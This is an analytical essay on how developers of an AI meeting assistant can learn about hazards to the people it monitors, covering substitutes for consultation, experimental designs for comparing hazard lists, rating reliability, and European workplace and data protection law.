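Unlike the people an assistant monitors, expert testers can examine the software. An employee can't see whether the assistant deletes her voice recordings when she leaves the company, but a tester can find out by creating an account, closing it and looking for what remains. Testers can also stage a call, have the client hang up and check whether the recording continues. For hazards like these, testing would produce better evidence than interviewing monitored people.

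Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, is less useful when the harm comes from somebody using the product as intended. Zhou and colleagues argue that automated red teaming depends on threat models written in advance and often misses harms that arise between groups of people. Human testers may also miss these harms if their instructions mention only an outsider who wants to steal recordings. They would have no reason to log in as a manager and search a year of transcripts for an excuse to dismiss someone. The developer could give them that task, but would first have to think of the manager as a threat.

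Govers and colleagues note that non-disclosure agreements generally hide what red teams do, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how well expert testing works. Replacing the experts with models would not be safe. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) found that models and human experts answer security surveys in systematically different ways, and recommends using models only to try out a survey or suggest hypotheses.

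A developer could instead train monitored people as testers. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a study in which people from stereotyped groups tried to make a language model produce stereotypes about their own group. Most were surprised by how readily it did so. The experience made AI risk feel like a personal threat to them rather than an intellectual concern. An employee who spends an afternoon getting an assistant to write unfair notes about people like her might react similarly, a drawback that hiring outside experts would avoid.

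### The case for substitutes and the case against

The best argument for substitutes is that many hazards are hard to notice but easy to understand once somebody has pointed them out. The nannies who described employers using camera footage as an excuse to fire them helped get that hazard into print. Other developers can now read about it, or use a model trained on similar accounts, without asking another nanny to risk her job. A model can also suggest possible risks in minutes, generate new ones whenever the product changes, and cover people who are almost impossible to recruit, such as a housemate overheard on a call.

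When there are many scenarios to rate, a substitute for human raters can be the only practical choice. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) used a model to rate scenarios of harm because having lay people rate them all would have taken too much time and money. But the researchers still needed people to rate 234 scenarios first, with six or seven judging each, to align the model with human opinion.

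The strongest objection is that a model or a checklist can only draw on what somebody has recorded, and much of what happens in a workplace goes unrecorded. There may be no record that a particular team stopped reading its summaries in March, or that the agency treats one bad note as a reason not to place a worker again. *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* (2025) summarises a related argument by Kapania and colleagues that a model can mention an experience such as poor sleep but has no personal history behind the remark, and that it blends many people's views into one. Better models may predict more accurately what employees usually do, but developers still can't learn from them what one company's employees are doing.

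This objection is more serious for ranking hazards than for adding them. A model could easily suggest that employees might not read the summaries, but the developer still wouldn't know whether to assume that people catch nine errors in ten or one in four. Models have sometimes estimated risks well. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a model's estimates of the probabilities in a ransomware attack were within 6% of human experts' on average. But security experts have written a great deal about ransomware, which may have helped the model. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found that models generally rated security risks lower than experts did. The gap was smaller for threats from outside an organisation, so models may be less reliable on risks that come from an employee's own manager.

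Substitutes also do nothing for a person's right to a say, however accurate their lists of hazards.

### What each might catch in the meeting assistant

The ratings below are the author's untested judgments. They assume a competent team that knows how the software works but has not spoken to anyone the software monitors.

| Hazard or weakness | Checklist or taxonomy | Software such as Farsight | Simulated stakeholders | Expert testers |
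|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits a task to the wrong person | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely, with an error rate |
| Keeps recording after the client hangs up | Possible | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Keeps a former employee's data | Likely | Possible | Possible | Likely |
| Lets a manager search for an excuse to dismiss someone | Possible | Likely | Likely | Only if told to act as the manager |
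| Makes employees speak less or avoid meetings | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Unlikely |
| Produces notes that an agency uses to decide a worker's next job | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Unlikely |
| Relies on corrections from employees who rarely read the summaries | Unlikely | Possible, as a guess | Possible, as a guess | Unlikely |

If these ratings are roughly right, a developer who combined all four methods could list most of these hazards without an interview. Interviewing an employee to establish that wrong names in a summary are a problem would waste her time and put her at some risk at work. She could help far more with the last two rows, where the developer needs to know what people do with the notes and whether anyone corrects them.

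Simulation can help developers prepare for such interviews. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated respondents to look for survey questions that different groups might misunderstand, before any real person answers them. Developers should be more careful with hazards that a model generates, because in Zhou and colleagues' experiment the list a team started from seems to have influenced what it found next. This is another reason to ask the open questions first.

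## Measuring whether consultation changed the list of risks

No published study seems to have compared the hazards developers list for an AI assistant with and without help from the people it monitors. Zhou and colleagues say that their simulated stakeholders still need to be compared with workshops of highly vulnerable people. A test comparing developers' lists isn't hard to design, and a company with a deployed meeting assistant could run one. Similar comparisons by hospital safety researchers show what can go wrong.

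### Setting up the comparison

The organiser forms teams of six:

- Developers alone: six developers.
- Developers with a tool: six developers using software such as Farsight.
- Managers' team: three developers and three managers who use the assistant.
- Monitored people's team: three developers, two employees and a client.
- Control team: three developers and three different managers.

Every team gets the same written description of the assistant, the same instructions and 90 minutes. In the Farsight study, Wang and colleagues asked people to write down who each harm would affect and how. They told participants to aim for as many harms as possible, and also for the most likely and most severe ones. For the meeting assistant, adding a column for the cause would help show when a team finds a new way for a known harm to happen.

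The organiser should assign developers to teams at random, because a developer who built the performance notes could add a lot to any team's list. The organiser cannot randomly assign who is monitored, and managers differ from employees in pay and seniority as well as in control over the assistant. Recruiting both groups from similar companies reduces this problem. The employees should not work for any of the managers, and everyone should write alone and anonymously before the team talks.

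The closest precedent is a test at a London service that monitors patients on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared the risks that two groups of five staff found in the same process. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. One used SWIFT, in which a facilitator asks "what if" questions about each step, and listed 61 risks. The other used HFMEA, in which people work out how each step could fail and rate the failures, and listed 72. The SWIFT session took two hours and the HFMEA session took six, so the second list may be longer only because that group had more time.

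The same facilitators ran both sessions, one after the other. They tried not to carry ideas from the first group to the second, but this is difficult. A facilitator who hears an employee complain in the morning about recordings that continue after a call could easily steer the managers towards the same hazard in the afternoon. If there are several teams of each kind, the organiser can vary which kind goes first.

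Both groups also worked from a diagram that covered only tasks under the service's own control. Earlier investigations had found the most serious risks when patients moved between services, and both lists largely missed these. If the description of the meeting assistant ends with it sending out the summary, every team may overlook what an agency does with the performance notes. The test would then understate what an agency worker could have added.

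### Why the test needs a second group of managers

Any extra group will probably list something new, even if its members have the same role as the people already consulted. In *Is failure mode and effect analysis reliable?*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) had two mixed teams of hospital staff apply the same method to the same two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, so the second team added 33 failures to the first team's list.

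People who test software for ease of use have the same problem. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four video recordings of people using a product. Of the 93 problems the evaluators found, 46% were noticed by only one evaluator. Researchers often measure agreement between two evaluators by dividing the number of problems both found by the number either found. MeasuringU's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* collected 33 studies and found median agreement of 27%, ranging from 4% to 75%. An overlap of a third between managers and employees would therefore be unremarkable, and would not by itself show that the two groups see different things.

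Some invented numbers show how the control team helps. Suppose the managers' team lists 40 hazards. The monitored people's team and the control team each list 30, and the organiser compares both lists with the original 40:

| Second list | Hazards listed | Shared with the first 40 | New | Combined total | Overlap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored people's team | 30 | 18 | 12 | 52 | 18/52, about 0.35 |
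| Control team | 30 | 24 | 6 | 46 | 24/46, about 0.52 |

Without the control team, the developer would credit the monitored people with all 12 new hazards, even though another session with managers would have added 6. The gain due to perspective is therefore 6. To find out which 6 of the 12 another group of managers would have missed, the developer has to read the hazards, because the subtraction gives only their number.

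A gain of 6 could also be luck, because it comes from one team of each kind. Suppose the number of new hazards found by teams of the same kind has a standard deviation of about three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6, the developer would need about six control teams and six teams of monitored people, or 72 people in total. If the standard deviation is six, it would need about 17 teams of each kind, or 204 people. Collecting more hazards from each team does not replace adding teams, because one talkative employee can influence everything her team writes. A developer who can run only one team of each kind should report the result as an example and not claim that monitored people generally find more hazards.

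The two shorter lists are the same length here. If the monitored people's team had listed 45 hazards, it would probably have had more new ones simply because its list was longer. The organiser could then draw 30 of the 45 at random, count the new ones, and average the count over many draws.

Evaluators can also check whether the 12 new hazards appear in the lists from the developers who worked alone or with the tool. If the team using the tool found ten of them, the developer could reasonably use the tool to add hazards next time and keep its interviews for questions the tool can't answer.

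### Deciding which hazards are the same

All these counts depend on someone deciding whether two entries describe the same hazard. Two members of Potts's team compared the warfarin lists independently and at first agreed only moderately. For example, one group had written that staff might be unaware of a patient's transport needs, and the other that staff might fail to identify any special requirements. The researchers added a category for such partial matches and settled the remaining disagreements by discussion. They matched 17 of the 61 SWIFT risks fully and 11 partly, and found no match for the other 33.

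Some disagreement about which problems match may be unavoidable. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators test software and then match the problems on their lists, individually and in teams. Ten experts separately matched the same problems. Individuals, teams and experts fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar. Hornbæk and Frøkjær propose treating matching as a way of making sense of problems, without assuming that a correct answer exists.

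For the meeting assistant, a sensible rule is that two entries match if they have the same cause, affect the same people and lead to the same harm. An employee could get an unfair appraisal because the assistant credited her with somebody else's task, or because her manager searched a year of transcripts for a lapse. Better speech recognition would help with only the first. If the organiser merged them under "unfair appraisal", the test would miss new causes of a harm already listed, which are one of the main things monitored people might contribute. Splitting entries too finely would inflate the count, since "misspells a name" and "gets a name wrong" could count as two hazards.

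The choice of rule can matter more than the consultation. Suppose that, on a second look, six of the monitored people's 12 new hazards partly match something on the managers' list, and so do two of the control team's six:

| How partial matches count | New from monitored people | New from control team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| As new hazards | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| As half a match | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| As full matches | 6 | 4 | 2 |

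The developer should publish all three rows, or choose a rule before anyone sees the lists.

The people who merge duplicates should not know which team wrote each entry, because someone who believes in consultation may be more inclined to see an employee's entry as new. Removing the team's name isn't enough, since a phrase like "my manager" can still reveal the source. Before the merging starts, someone who takes no part in it should rewrite every entry in neutral language and shuffle them. Wang and colleagues also shuffled the harms on their list before having them rated.

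Software can speed up the matching, but people should check the results. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) used software to remove near-duplicates from the risks developers had listed in their AI models' documentation. A check showed that this had only partly worked, so two of the researchers went through the risks by hand. They kept the most informative entry in each set of duplicates. That would be a good rule here too, because the extra detail may be what an employee contributed.

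If a language model suggests matches, people should record their own judgements before they see its suggestions. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) used three models to classify security incidents. A human reviewer labelled each incident from its text, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision.

### Estimating what everyone missed

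Two overlapping lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards neither group found. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. According to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*, a study of deaths at work in Norway, the Danish scientist Carl Georg Johannes Petersen first tried it in the 1890s on plaice in a fjord. A researcher catches some fish, marks them and puts them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the fjord.

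In the example, the monitored people found 18 of the managers' 40 hazards, or 45%. If they also found 45% of all the hazards that exist, their 30 must be 45% of the total:

40 × 30 / 18 ≈ 67

The combined list has 52 hazards, so about 15 would still be missing. With small numbers, statisticians often prefer Chapman's version of the formula, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end. It gives 41 × 31 / 19 − 1, or about 66 hazards in total.

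The calculation assumes that finding a hazard on one list makes it neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Managers and employees probably break this assumption, because each group may easily see hazards that the other cannot. Suppose the assistant has 52 hazards. Both groups can see 18 of them, only the managers can see another 22, and only the employees can see the remaining 12. Each group lists everything it can see, so no hazard is missed, but the formula still gives 67. The estimate is 15 too high because the formula counts a small overlap as evidence that both groups missed hazards, even when the overlap is small only because they can see different ones.

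When two groups overlook the same hazards, the formula makes the opposite error and underestimates the total. The managers' team and the control team share 24 hazards, so the formula gives 40 × 30 / 24, or 50. The true total must be higher, because the managers and the monitored people have already found 52 between them. A developer that consulted only managers could calculate that its list was 92% complete (46 of 50) while missing hazards that monitored employees could have named.

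Lists can also overlap because one group has heard from the other. *Getting the whole story* (Van Dael, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) matched patients' complaints with staff incident reports at a large London hospital and found 446 events in both. Staff had filed 123 of those reports because a patient had raised a concern. If the meeting assistant's managers have dealt with complaints from their staff, their list may overlap with the employees' for the same reason.

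*Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of attempts to count cases of disease, recommends using at least three lists, because it is impossible to tell from only two whether they depend on each other. Potts and colleagues had only two. Counting partial matches as half, they estimated that the warfarin service had about 190 risks, of which the two groups had found roughly 110. They say the estimate holds only "under certain assumptions", and it is best read as a sign that many risks were probably still unlisted.

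A better check is to plant a known number of hazards. Software engineers have tested capture-recapture this way. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a paper on computer-checked mathematics, describes experiments by Briand and colleagues in which professionals inspected four documents containing between 15 and 29 known defects that had been deliberately put back. The organiser could stage a meeting, change ten of the assistant's settings for the worse and see how many each team notices. This would measure how well people spot hazards that somebody already knows about, but not how well they find the ones only an employee could have thought of.

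### Rating how serious the hazards are

Twelve new hazards might all be trivial, so the test also needs ratings of each hazard's likelihood and severity. But these ratings can be unreliable. Three raters judged each harm in the Farsight study, and their average weighted kappa (a measure of agreement) was only 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity.

Kappa measures how much more often two raters agree than they would by chance. It is 1 if they always agree, 0 if they agree only as often as expected by chance, and negative if they agree less often. Suppose two raters sort 100 hazards into "likely" and "unlikely", and each calls half of them likely. They would agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 60, that is 10 of the 50 possible agreements beyond chance, so kappa is 10/50, or 0.2. Weighted kappa also gives partial credit when ratings are close, such as a 3 and a 4 on a four-point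 scale.

By a common convention, kappa values from 0 to 0.20 count as "slight" agreement. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently people classify a type of broken arm, follows the convention but notes that the boundaries are arbitrary. Kappa can also be low when most ratings are the same, even if the raters usually agree. If each rater calls 90 of the 100 hazards likely, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so agreeing on 84 gives a kappa of only 0.11. A developer should therefore also report the percentage of agreement.

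Kappa suits ratings and the judgements about matching, on which Potts's two researchers initially had a kappa of 0.48. It doesn't suit the lists themselves because, as MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* explains, counts in a table of discoveries mean something different from counts in a table of ratings. In particular, nobody can count the hazards that neither group found.

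Averaging scores can hide disagreement between raters. In the Farsight study, three raters used a scale from 1 to 4 to score the risk that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation. They gave it 1, 4 and 3 for likelihood and 1, 3 and 4 for severity. Both averages are about 2.7, which suggests a middling risk that none of the raters described. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rater who gave the higher scores may have known something about how journalists use such tools.

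Recruiting more experts does not necessarily help. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health prompts. Although they shared a rubric and had similar training, their agreement fell well below the usual minimum, and they disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Their differences were consistent. In interviews, one put safety first, another cared more about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. Averaging more ratings reduces random error, but it doesn't resolve differences like these.

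People who suffer a harm also tend to rate it differently from those who run the system. In 60% of the 446 hospital events that Van Dael and colleagues matched, patients reported greater harm than staff did. Patients described 78 events as causing major harm or death, and staff had recorded 69% of these as a near miss or as causing little or no harm. Patients agreed about every event that staff considered major. This doesn't prove that the patients were right, since they had all been unhappy enough to complain. They were also writing later, when more of the harm may have become visible. But a list ranked by staff ratings alone would have put most of the events that patients considered most serious near the bottom.

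Monitored people have their own biases. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models can harm disabled people, used four raters whose typical scores ranged from 2 to 4. Each gave the highest scores to harms close to their own disability, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost exactly the same order. For the meeting assistant, it would be sensible to have managers and monitored people rate every hazard separately, without knowing who listed it, and to compare the groups' rankings before their scores.

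Some of the numbers can come from data instead of opinion. Testers can measure how often the assistant credits a task to the wrong person, and employees can report how often anyone corrects the mistake. The employee can best judge how losing a bonus would affect her.

The organiser could then compare each group's top five hazards, since a developer with limited time may fix only those. This comparison also needs the control team. If two groups of managers have only two of their top five in common, a similar result for managers and employees would be little evidence that consulting employees changed the priorities. In the warfarin study, the HFMEA group gave its highest risk rating to 12 hazards it wanted to analyse further, and the SWIFT group, with the same mix of jobs, had fully matched none of them.

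Combining the scores can also distort the order in which hazards are ranked. HFMEA's parent method, failure mode and effects analysis, usually multiplies scores out of ten for severity, probability and how hard a failure is to detect. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, object that such scores show only an order, so a severity score of 8 does not mean a hazard is twice as severe as one scoring 4. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 give the same product, 192, as scores of 8, 3 and 8, but raising severity by one point adds 64 in the first case and 24 in the second. Multiplying measured quantities, such as 60 meetings by an error rate of one in 50, does not have this problem.

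### Checking the list against what happens later

Incidents give the developer evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the list. Shebl and colleagues compared the failures their two hospital groups had predicted with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of a kind the groups had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type of incident, which neither group had thought of. The groups had also expected much worse harm than the reports described. They may have been too pessimistic, or 22 incidents over three years may be too few to include a rare disaster.

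When a list of risks is checked against recorded incidents, the result depends heavily on who keeps the records. Lambros and Wilson checked a list of security risks in applications built on language models. The list is published by OWASP, a software security organisation, and both of them help lead the project that produces it. They compared the experts' ranking of the risks with one based on 6,639 incidents. Agreement between the rankings was low (kappa was about 0.20), and the margin of error included no agreement beyond chance. But all except 342 of the incidents came from databases of software vulnerabilities, which would not include an employee's unfair appraisal.

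Incident records can reveal risks that several groups neglect. Rao and colleagues compared the risks developers had documented with those in academic work and with 869 real incidents. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of the incidents, but both developers and researchers had given them too little attention. Comparing only the two groups would not have revealed this.

For the meeting assistant, the developer could keep the lists for a year and log every correction, complaint and challenge to an appraisal. It should also interview employees who took no part in the original sessions, because many problems will never be logged. Each problem that occurred counts in favour of every team that predicted it. The log should also record fixes, so that a team isn't penalised for predicting a hazard that the developer fixed before it occurred.

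### What 47 ethics documents can't settle

When there is no experiment, people may cite evidence that organisations which consult more do better work. *Artificial intelligence ethics has a black box problem* (Bélisle-Pipon, Monteferrante and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 major documents on AI ethics. Only 38% (about 18 documents) reported engaging stakeholders, and 9% (about four) reported involving citizens. The documents that reported engagement gave guidance that was more comprehensive and easier to apply.

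This is what we would expect if consultation helps, but there are other explanations. An organisation with a large budget can pay for both workshops and a longer document, and one that sets out to be thorough may want both. Private companies were the least likely to engage stakeholders, so part of the difference could be between companies and public bodies. The reviewers could count only the engagement that documents described, so they may partly have been comparing more detailed documents with less detailed ones.

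A funder could remove these problems by choosing at random which of several similar organisations get money for consultation, then having people who don't know which ones were funded judge the guidance. Reviewing more documents would not remove them. Even with random funding, the comparison would concern general principles, and a document can cover fairness, privacy and accountability comprehensively without mentioning that a meeting assistant keeps recording after the client hangs up. The review has only about four documents involving citizens, so it provides even less evidence about monitored people in particular.

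### Judging a developer's claim

Someone who reads that a developer "identified new risks by consulting workers" can ask:

1. Did the assistant observe the people consulted, or did they control it?
2. Did the developer save a dated copy of its own list before the first session?
3. Can it describe each new hazard, including who could be harmed and how?
4. How many new hazards did a second group of users add, with the same numbers and the same time?
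5. Did the people who merged duplicates know where each entry came from, and does the gain survive if partial matches count as full ones?
6. Who rated severity, how well did they agree, and did monitored people's ratings appear separately?
7. Has anyone compared the list with later problems, including those that employees never reported?

Few developers will have good answers to all seven questions. A small company may not be able to afford a second group of managers, but it can save a dated list of risks and describe what changed. It can then fairly say, for example, that employees told it about 12 hazards it had not listed, as long as it doesn't claim that only employees could have found them.

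## Whether reported risks change the product

Suppose an employee in the session tells the developer that her manager signs the assistant's performance notes before she sees them, so she can't correct a task it wrongly credited to her. The facilitator writes this down, and the developer adds it to its list of risks. A product manager must then decide that it deserves an engineer's time. The sales team may object because customers like notes that are ready to sign, and the chief executive may have already promised the feature to a large customer. If the developer builds a way for employees to check the notes first, the employer may switch it off. The risk can go unaddressed at any of these points, even if no one denies that it is real.

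No study seems to track individual hazards from a consultation to a released product. The closest evidence comes from interviews with people who build AI systems and from research on systems that organisations abandoned.

### What ten practitioners described

Kallina and colleagues also interviewed ten of the AI practitioners they had surveyed, for about an hour each. Eight said that what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. Seven said it could conflict with their managers' or colleagues' beliefs about what the system should do. One said that "people are managing egos and careers", and another described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

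Eight of the ten interviewees said that their teams mostly involved outsiders late, once they had something to show them. By then, somebody had usually decided what the system was for. Nearly all the interviewees said that their own management or a customer's made this decision. None had worked out the objectives with users or affected non-users, and only three had used outsiders' views to check whether an objective was worth pursuing. An employee consulted about the meeting assistant at this stage might get the wording of the performance notes changed, but she would have little chance of persuading the developer that the assistant shouldn't write them.

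One interviewee had identified significant risks to a vulnerable group and raised them with management. The interviewee recalled management responding that the company would "do a bit" when bad press affected its numbers. The interviewee had already found the risks, so a longer list of risks would not have helped. Management was waiting for the risks to threaten the company's reputation. A developer that thinks this way would probably act faster on a leaked recording than on unfair appraisals, even if the appraisals harmed many more people.

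Nearly half the interviewees said their main difficulty was getting the company to act on what they had found. But ten interviewees are too few to show how common this is, and all had volunteered after answering a survey about involving stakeholders. Most saw themselves as mediators who argued for outsiders' interests, so they may remember refusals better than their managers would. Kallina and colleagues didn't count how many reported risks each company fixed. Some fixes suit everybody, since managers also need notes that credit tasks to the right person.

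### Systems that organisations abandoned

The biggest change a consultation could make is to stop a harmful system. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, studied why organisations abandon AI systems. They searched a public repository of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 cases in which an organisation had abandoned a system. Stakeholder feedback contributed to about half of these (the paper gives the number as both 45 and 48).

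Much of the feedback was backlash on social media, criticism from civil rights and privacy groups, or investigative journalism. In 77 of the 91 cases, the organisation had already released the system. The cases are good evidence that public pressure can stop a system after release, which fits the interviewee's story about bad press, but poor evidence that a private session with six employees could do the same.

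Chappidi and Singh also surveyed 28 practitioners, who described 12 systems that their organisations had abandoned and five that went ahead although the practitioner thought they should have been dropped. Stakeholder feedback was a factor in six of the 12 and two of the five. Eleven of the abandoned systems had development problems, such as poor data or weak performance, while only three had raised ethical concerns. One system that went ahead extracted details from leases. The practitioner had warned that some of its output might be made up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

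Cases in which consultation stopped a system are hard to find because people rarely publish anything about products that were never released. Abandoned projects also leave fewer documents, and the practitioners in the survey were more willing to describe systems they had continued. If an employee persuaded the developer to drop the performance notes before building them, customers would not hear of them and incident databases would have nothing to record. The lack of published cases is therefore weak evidence that consultation rarely stops a system.

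The count of 91 also leaves out organisations that changed a system but kept it, such as HireVue, which removed facial analysis from its software for screening job applicants. Changing a system may be a more realistic aim for monitored employees, who might get the performance notes removed while the assistant continues to take minutes.

Abandoned systems can also come back. Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called "Safe City", then years later appointed a new board to oversee it. A developer that drops a feature because of a consultation should therefore write down what would justify bringing it back.

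### Rights to be informed, consulted or to block

A developer that consults people voluntarily can ignore what they say. Some European laws give monitored people a stronger position, although most of these laws fall well short of a veto:

| Rule | Who is heard | When | Can they block the system? | Whose duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(9) | People whose data the system will process, or their representatives, "where appropriate" | During an impact assessment, before the processing starts | No | The data controller, usually the employer here |
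| AI Act, Article 26(7) | Nobody, but the employer must inform workers and their representatives | Before using a high-risk system at work, from 2 December 2027 | No | The deployer |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Affected groups, if the deployer chooses to involve them | Before first use, from 2 December 2027 | No | Some deployers, mainly those providing public services |
| Germany's Works Constitution Act, section 87 | The elected works council | Before the employer introduces monitoring technology or changes its use | Yes, unless a conciliation committee overrules it | The employer |
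| Platform Work Directive | Platform workers' representatives | Before a platform introduces automated monitoring or substantially changes it | No | The platform |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires an impact assessment before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Under Article 35(9), the organisation must also seek the views of the people whose data it will use, "where appropriate". These people include the client on the call as well as the employee, because the assistant processes data about both. The words "where appropriate" give the employer a good deal of discretion, and the article also protects commercial interests and security. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities advise organisations to record their reasons if they don't seek people's views or decide against them. The duty could also fall on the developer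 if it used the recordings for its own purposes, such as training a model.

These rules may change. On 21 October 2026, the EU's member states agreed their position on proposals to simplify data protection law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations between the EU's institutions come next (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so anyone relying on Article 35(9) should check the final text. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the original proposal weakens workers' data protection rights.

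The AI Act's workplace duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those intended to evaluate workers' performance. An assistant that drafts performance notes would probably qualify, but one that only takes minutes probably would not. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires employers to tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system, but not to ask for anyone's opinion. *Recital 92* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) explains that the Act leaves in place any duty to consult workers under other European or national laws.

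These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, postponed them to December 2027 for this kind of system. The regulation also exempts systems already on the market by then, including later copies of the same model, until their design changes significantly. An employer could therefore install an unchanged meeting assistant in 2029 and have no duty under Article 26 to tell its staff. Public authorities must comply by August 2030, even for exempt systems.

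Under Article 26, reports from workers could also lead an employer to suspend a system. If an employer has reason to think that using a high-risk system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the developer and the authorities. Evidence from a consultation could supply that reason, but the employer still decides, and one wrongly credited task would probably not be enough.

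Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess how a system affects fundamental rights. These include public bodies and private companies that provide public services, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, so a public hospital that used the performance notes would have to do an assessment but an ordinary software company would not. The assessment must name the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they could suffer, according to the European Commission's *Article 27*. The European Commission's *Recital 96* says deployers "could involve" representatives of those groups, but they can also complete the assessment without speaking to any.

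German works councils have much more power. Employees elect the council, and an employer can't introduce technology that monitors their behaviour or performance until the council agrees or a conciliation committee settles the dispute. German courts apply this rule to any technology capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer intends, so it would still apply if a manager said she never opened the recordings. The council could refuse to accept the performance notes unless employees see them first, and the employer would then need software that allows this. If enough German customers asked for the same setting, the developer would have a commercial reason to build it and might offer it elsewhere too.

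But a works council can only bargain over hazards it knows about, so it also benefits from asking employees what happens in their meetings. Many workplaces have no council, and a council doesn't represent the client.

The Platform Work Directive covers people who work through digital platforms, such as delivery riders, so it would not help the employees in the running example. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Platforms must consult workers' representatives about automated monitoring, but where workers have no representatives, the platform only has to inform them. The directive also bans some uses of data, including processing data about workers' emotional state or private conversations, which protects workers who are too afraid to object. Platforms often build their own software, so they can change the code in response to a complaint. With the meeting assistant,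 an employee's legal rights are mostly against her employer, which can change the settings but can't rewrite the software.

Kallina and colleagues suggest using the law to give companies a commercial reason to involve affected people. One proposal is a compulsory impact assessment at the very start of development, in which the company would report how it agreed the system's objectives with those affected. This would address late involvement better than any of the five rules in the table, which apply to the organisation using the system and may take effect long after the developer has designed it.

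### The developer's side

Developers have some good reasons for not acting on every risk reported to them. The most obvious is that customers control deployment. Employers decide how long to keep recordings, and managers decide whether to use the performance notes to pick people for redundancy. If a developer restricts these uses, customers who dislike the restrictions may buy a rival's product.

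But the developer decides which settings exist and what their defaults are. It could have recordings deleted after 30 days by default, for example, or prevent managers from signing notes that the employee hasn't seen. Article 26 of the AI Act will also give the developer's instructions more force by requiring employers to follow them when using high-risk systems. A customer could still ignore the instructions without the developer finding out, so a technical limit is safer. For hazards that only the customer can reduce, the developer can at least pass on the warning and name the setting involved.

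Monitored people may also disagree among themselves, as the domestic workers in Słupska's research did about cameras. With the meeting assistant, one employee may want detailed notes because her manager overlooks her work, and her colleague may want no notes at all. Even a fix that most people like can hurt someone. If employees could read their draft notes in full, one might learn what a colleague said about her while she was on leave.

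The hazards people report remain even when those people disagree about whether to have the feature. Both employees could accept that the assistant sometimes credits tasks to the wrong person. The developer could let them see and correct the tasks listed under their own names without showing them their colleagues' remarks. Where no design suits everyone, the developer has to choose one and should be able to say who loses from it. Letting each employee opt out would be a poor solution if the manager could see who had done so.

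The third argument is that some monitoring protects people who cannot protect themselves. A camera may deter a carer from mistreating a child or a care home resident. A recording of a meeting could prove that a manager had bullied someone. If the developer removed every feature that made a monitored person uncomfortable, it might leave somebody else in danger.

This is a strong argument for keeping some recordings, but it supports much less than developers might claim. Recordings can provide evidence of bullying without an AI drafting appraisals or the manager having access to the recordings. If the manager is the bully, that access makes things worse. The company could keep the recordings for a short time and let someone outside the team open them only after a complaint. A developer that relies on this argument should name the people it wants to protect and consult them too.

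### Recording what happened to each hazard

To find out whether a consultation changed the product, the developer needs a record that links each reported hazard to a decision, the reason for it and the person responsible for carrying it out. The developer should start the record before the first session, because people can easily misremember why they changed something.

One row for the meeting assistant, turned on its side and using invented details, might look like this:

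| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The assistant credits a task to the wrong person, and the manager signs the performance notes before that person can correct them |
| Who raised it | Five employees from four companies, three of them unprompted |
| Possible harm | An unfair appraisal and a lost bonus; for agency workers, fewer placements |
| What we checked | Testers found one wrong credit in 50 meetings. Employees think people correct one error in four, which leaves 0.9 errors a quarter for each employee |
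| Decision | Fix in part. Everyone will see the tasks listed under their name five working days before the manager can sign. Customers can't switch this off. We will keep the performance notes, which two employees asked us to remove |
| Reason | The person named is the most likely to notice an error. We are keeping the notes because customers who bring in a third of our revenue use them |
| Owner | Head of product |
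| Deadline and test | Release by 31 March 2027. By 30 September, no more than 0.3 errors a quarter for each employee should remain in signed notes |
| Reopen if | We miss that target, or a customer asks for an exemption |
| Participants told | 29 January 2027 |

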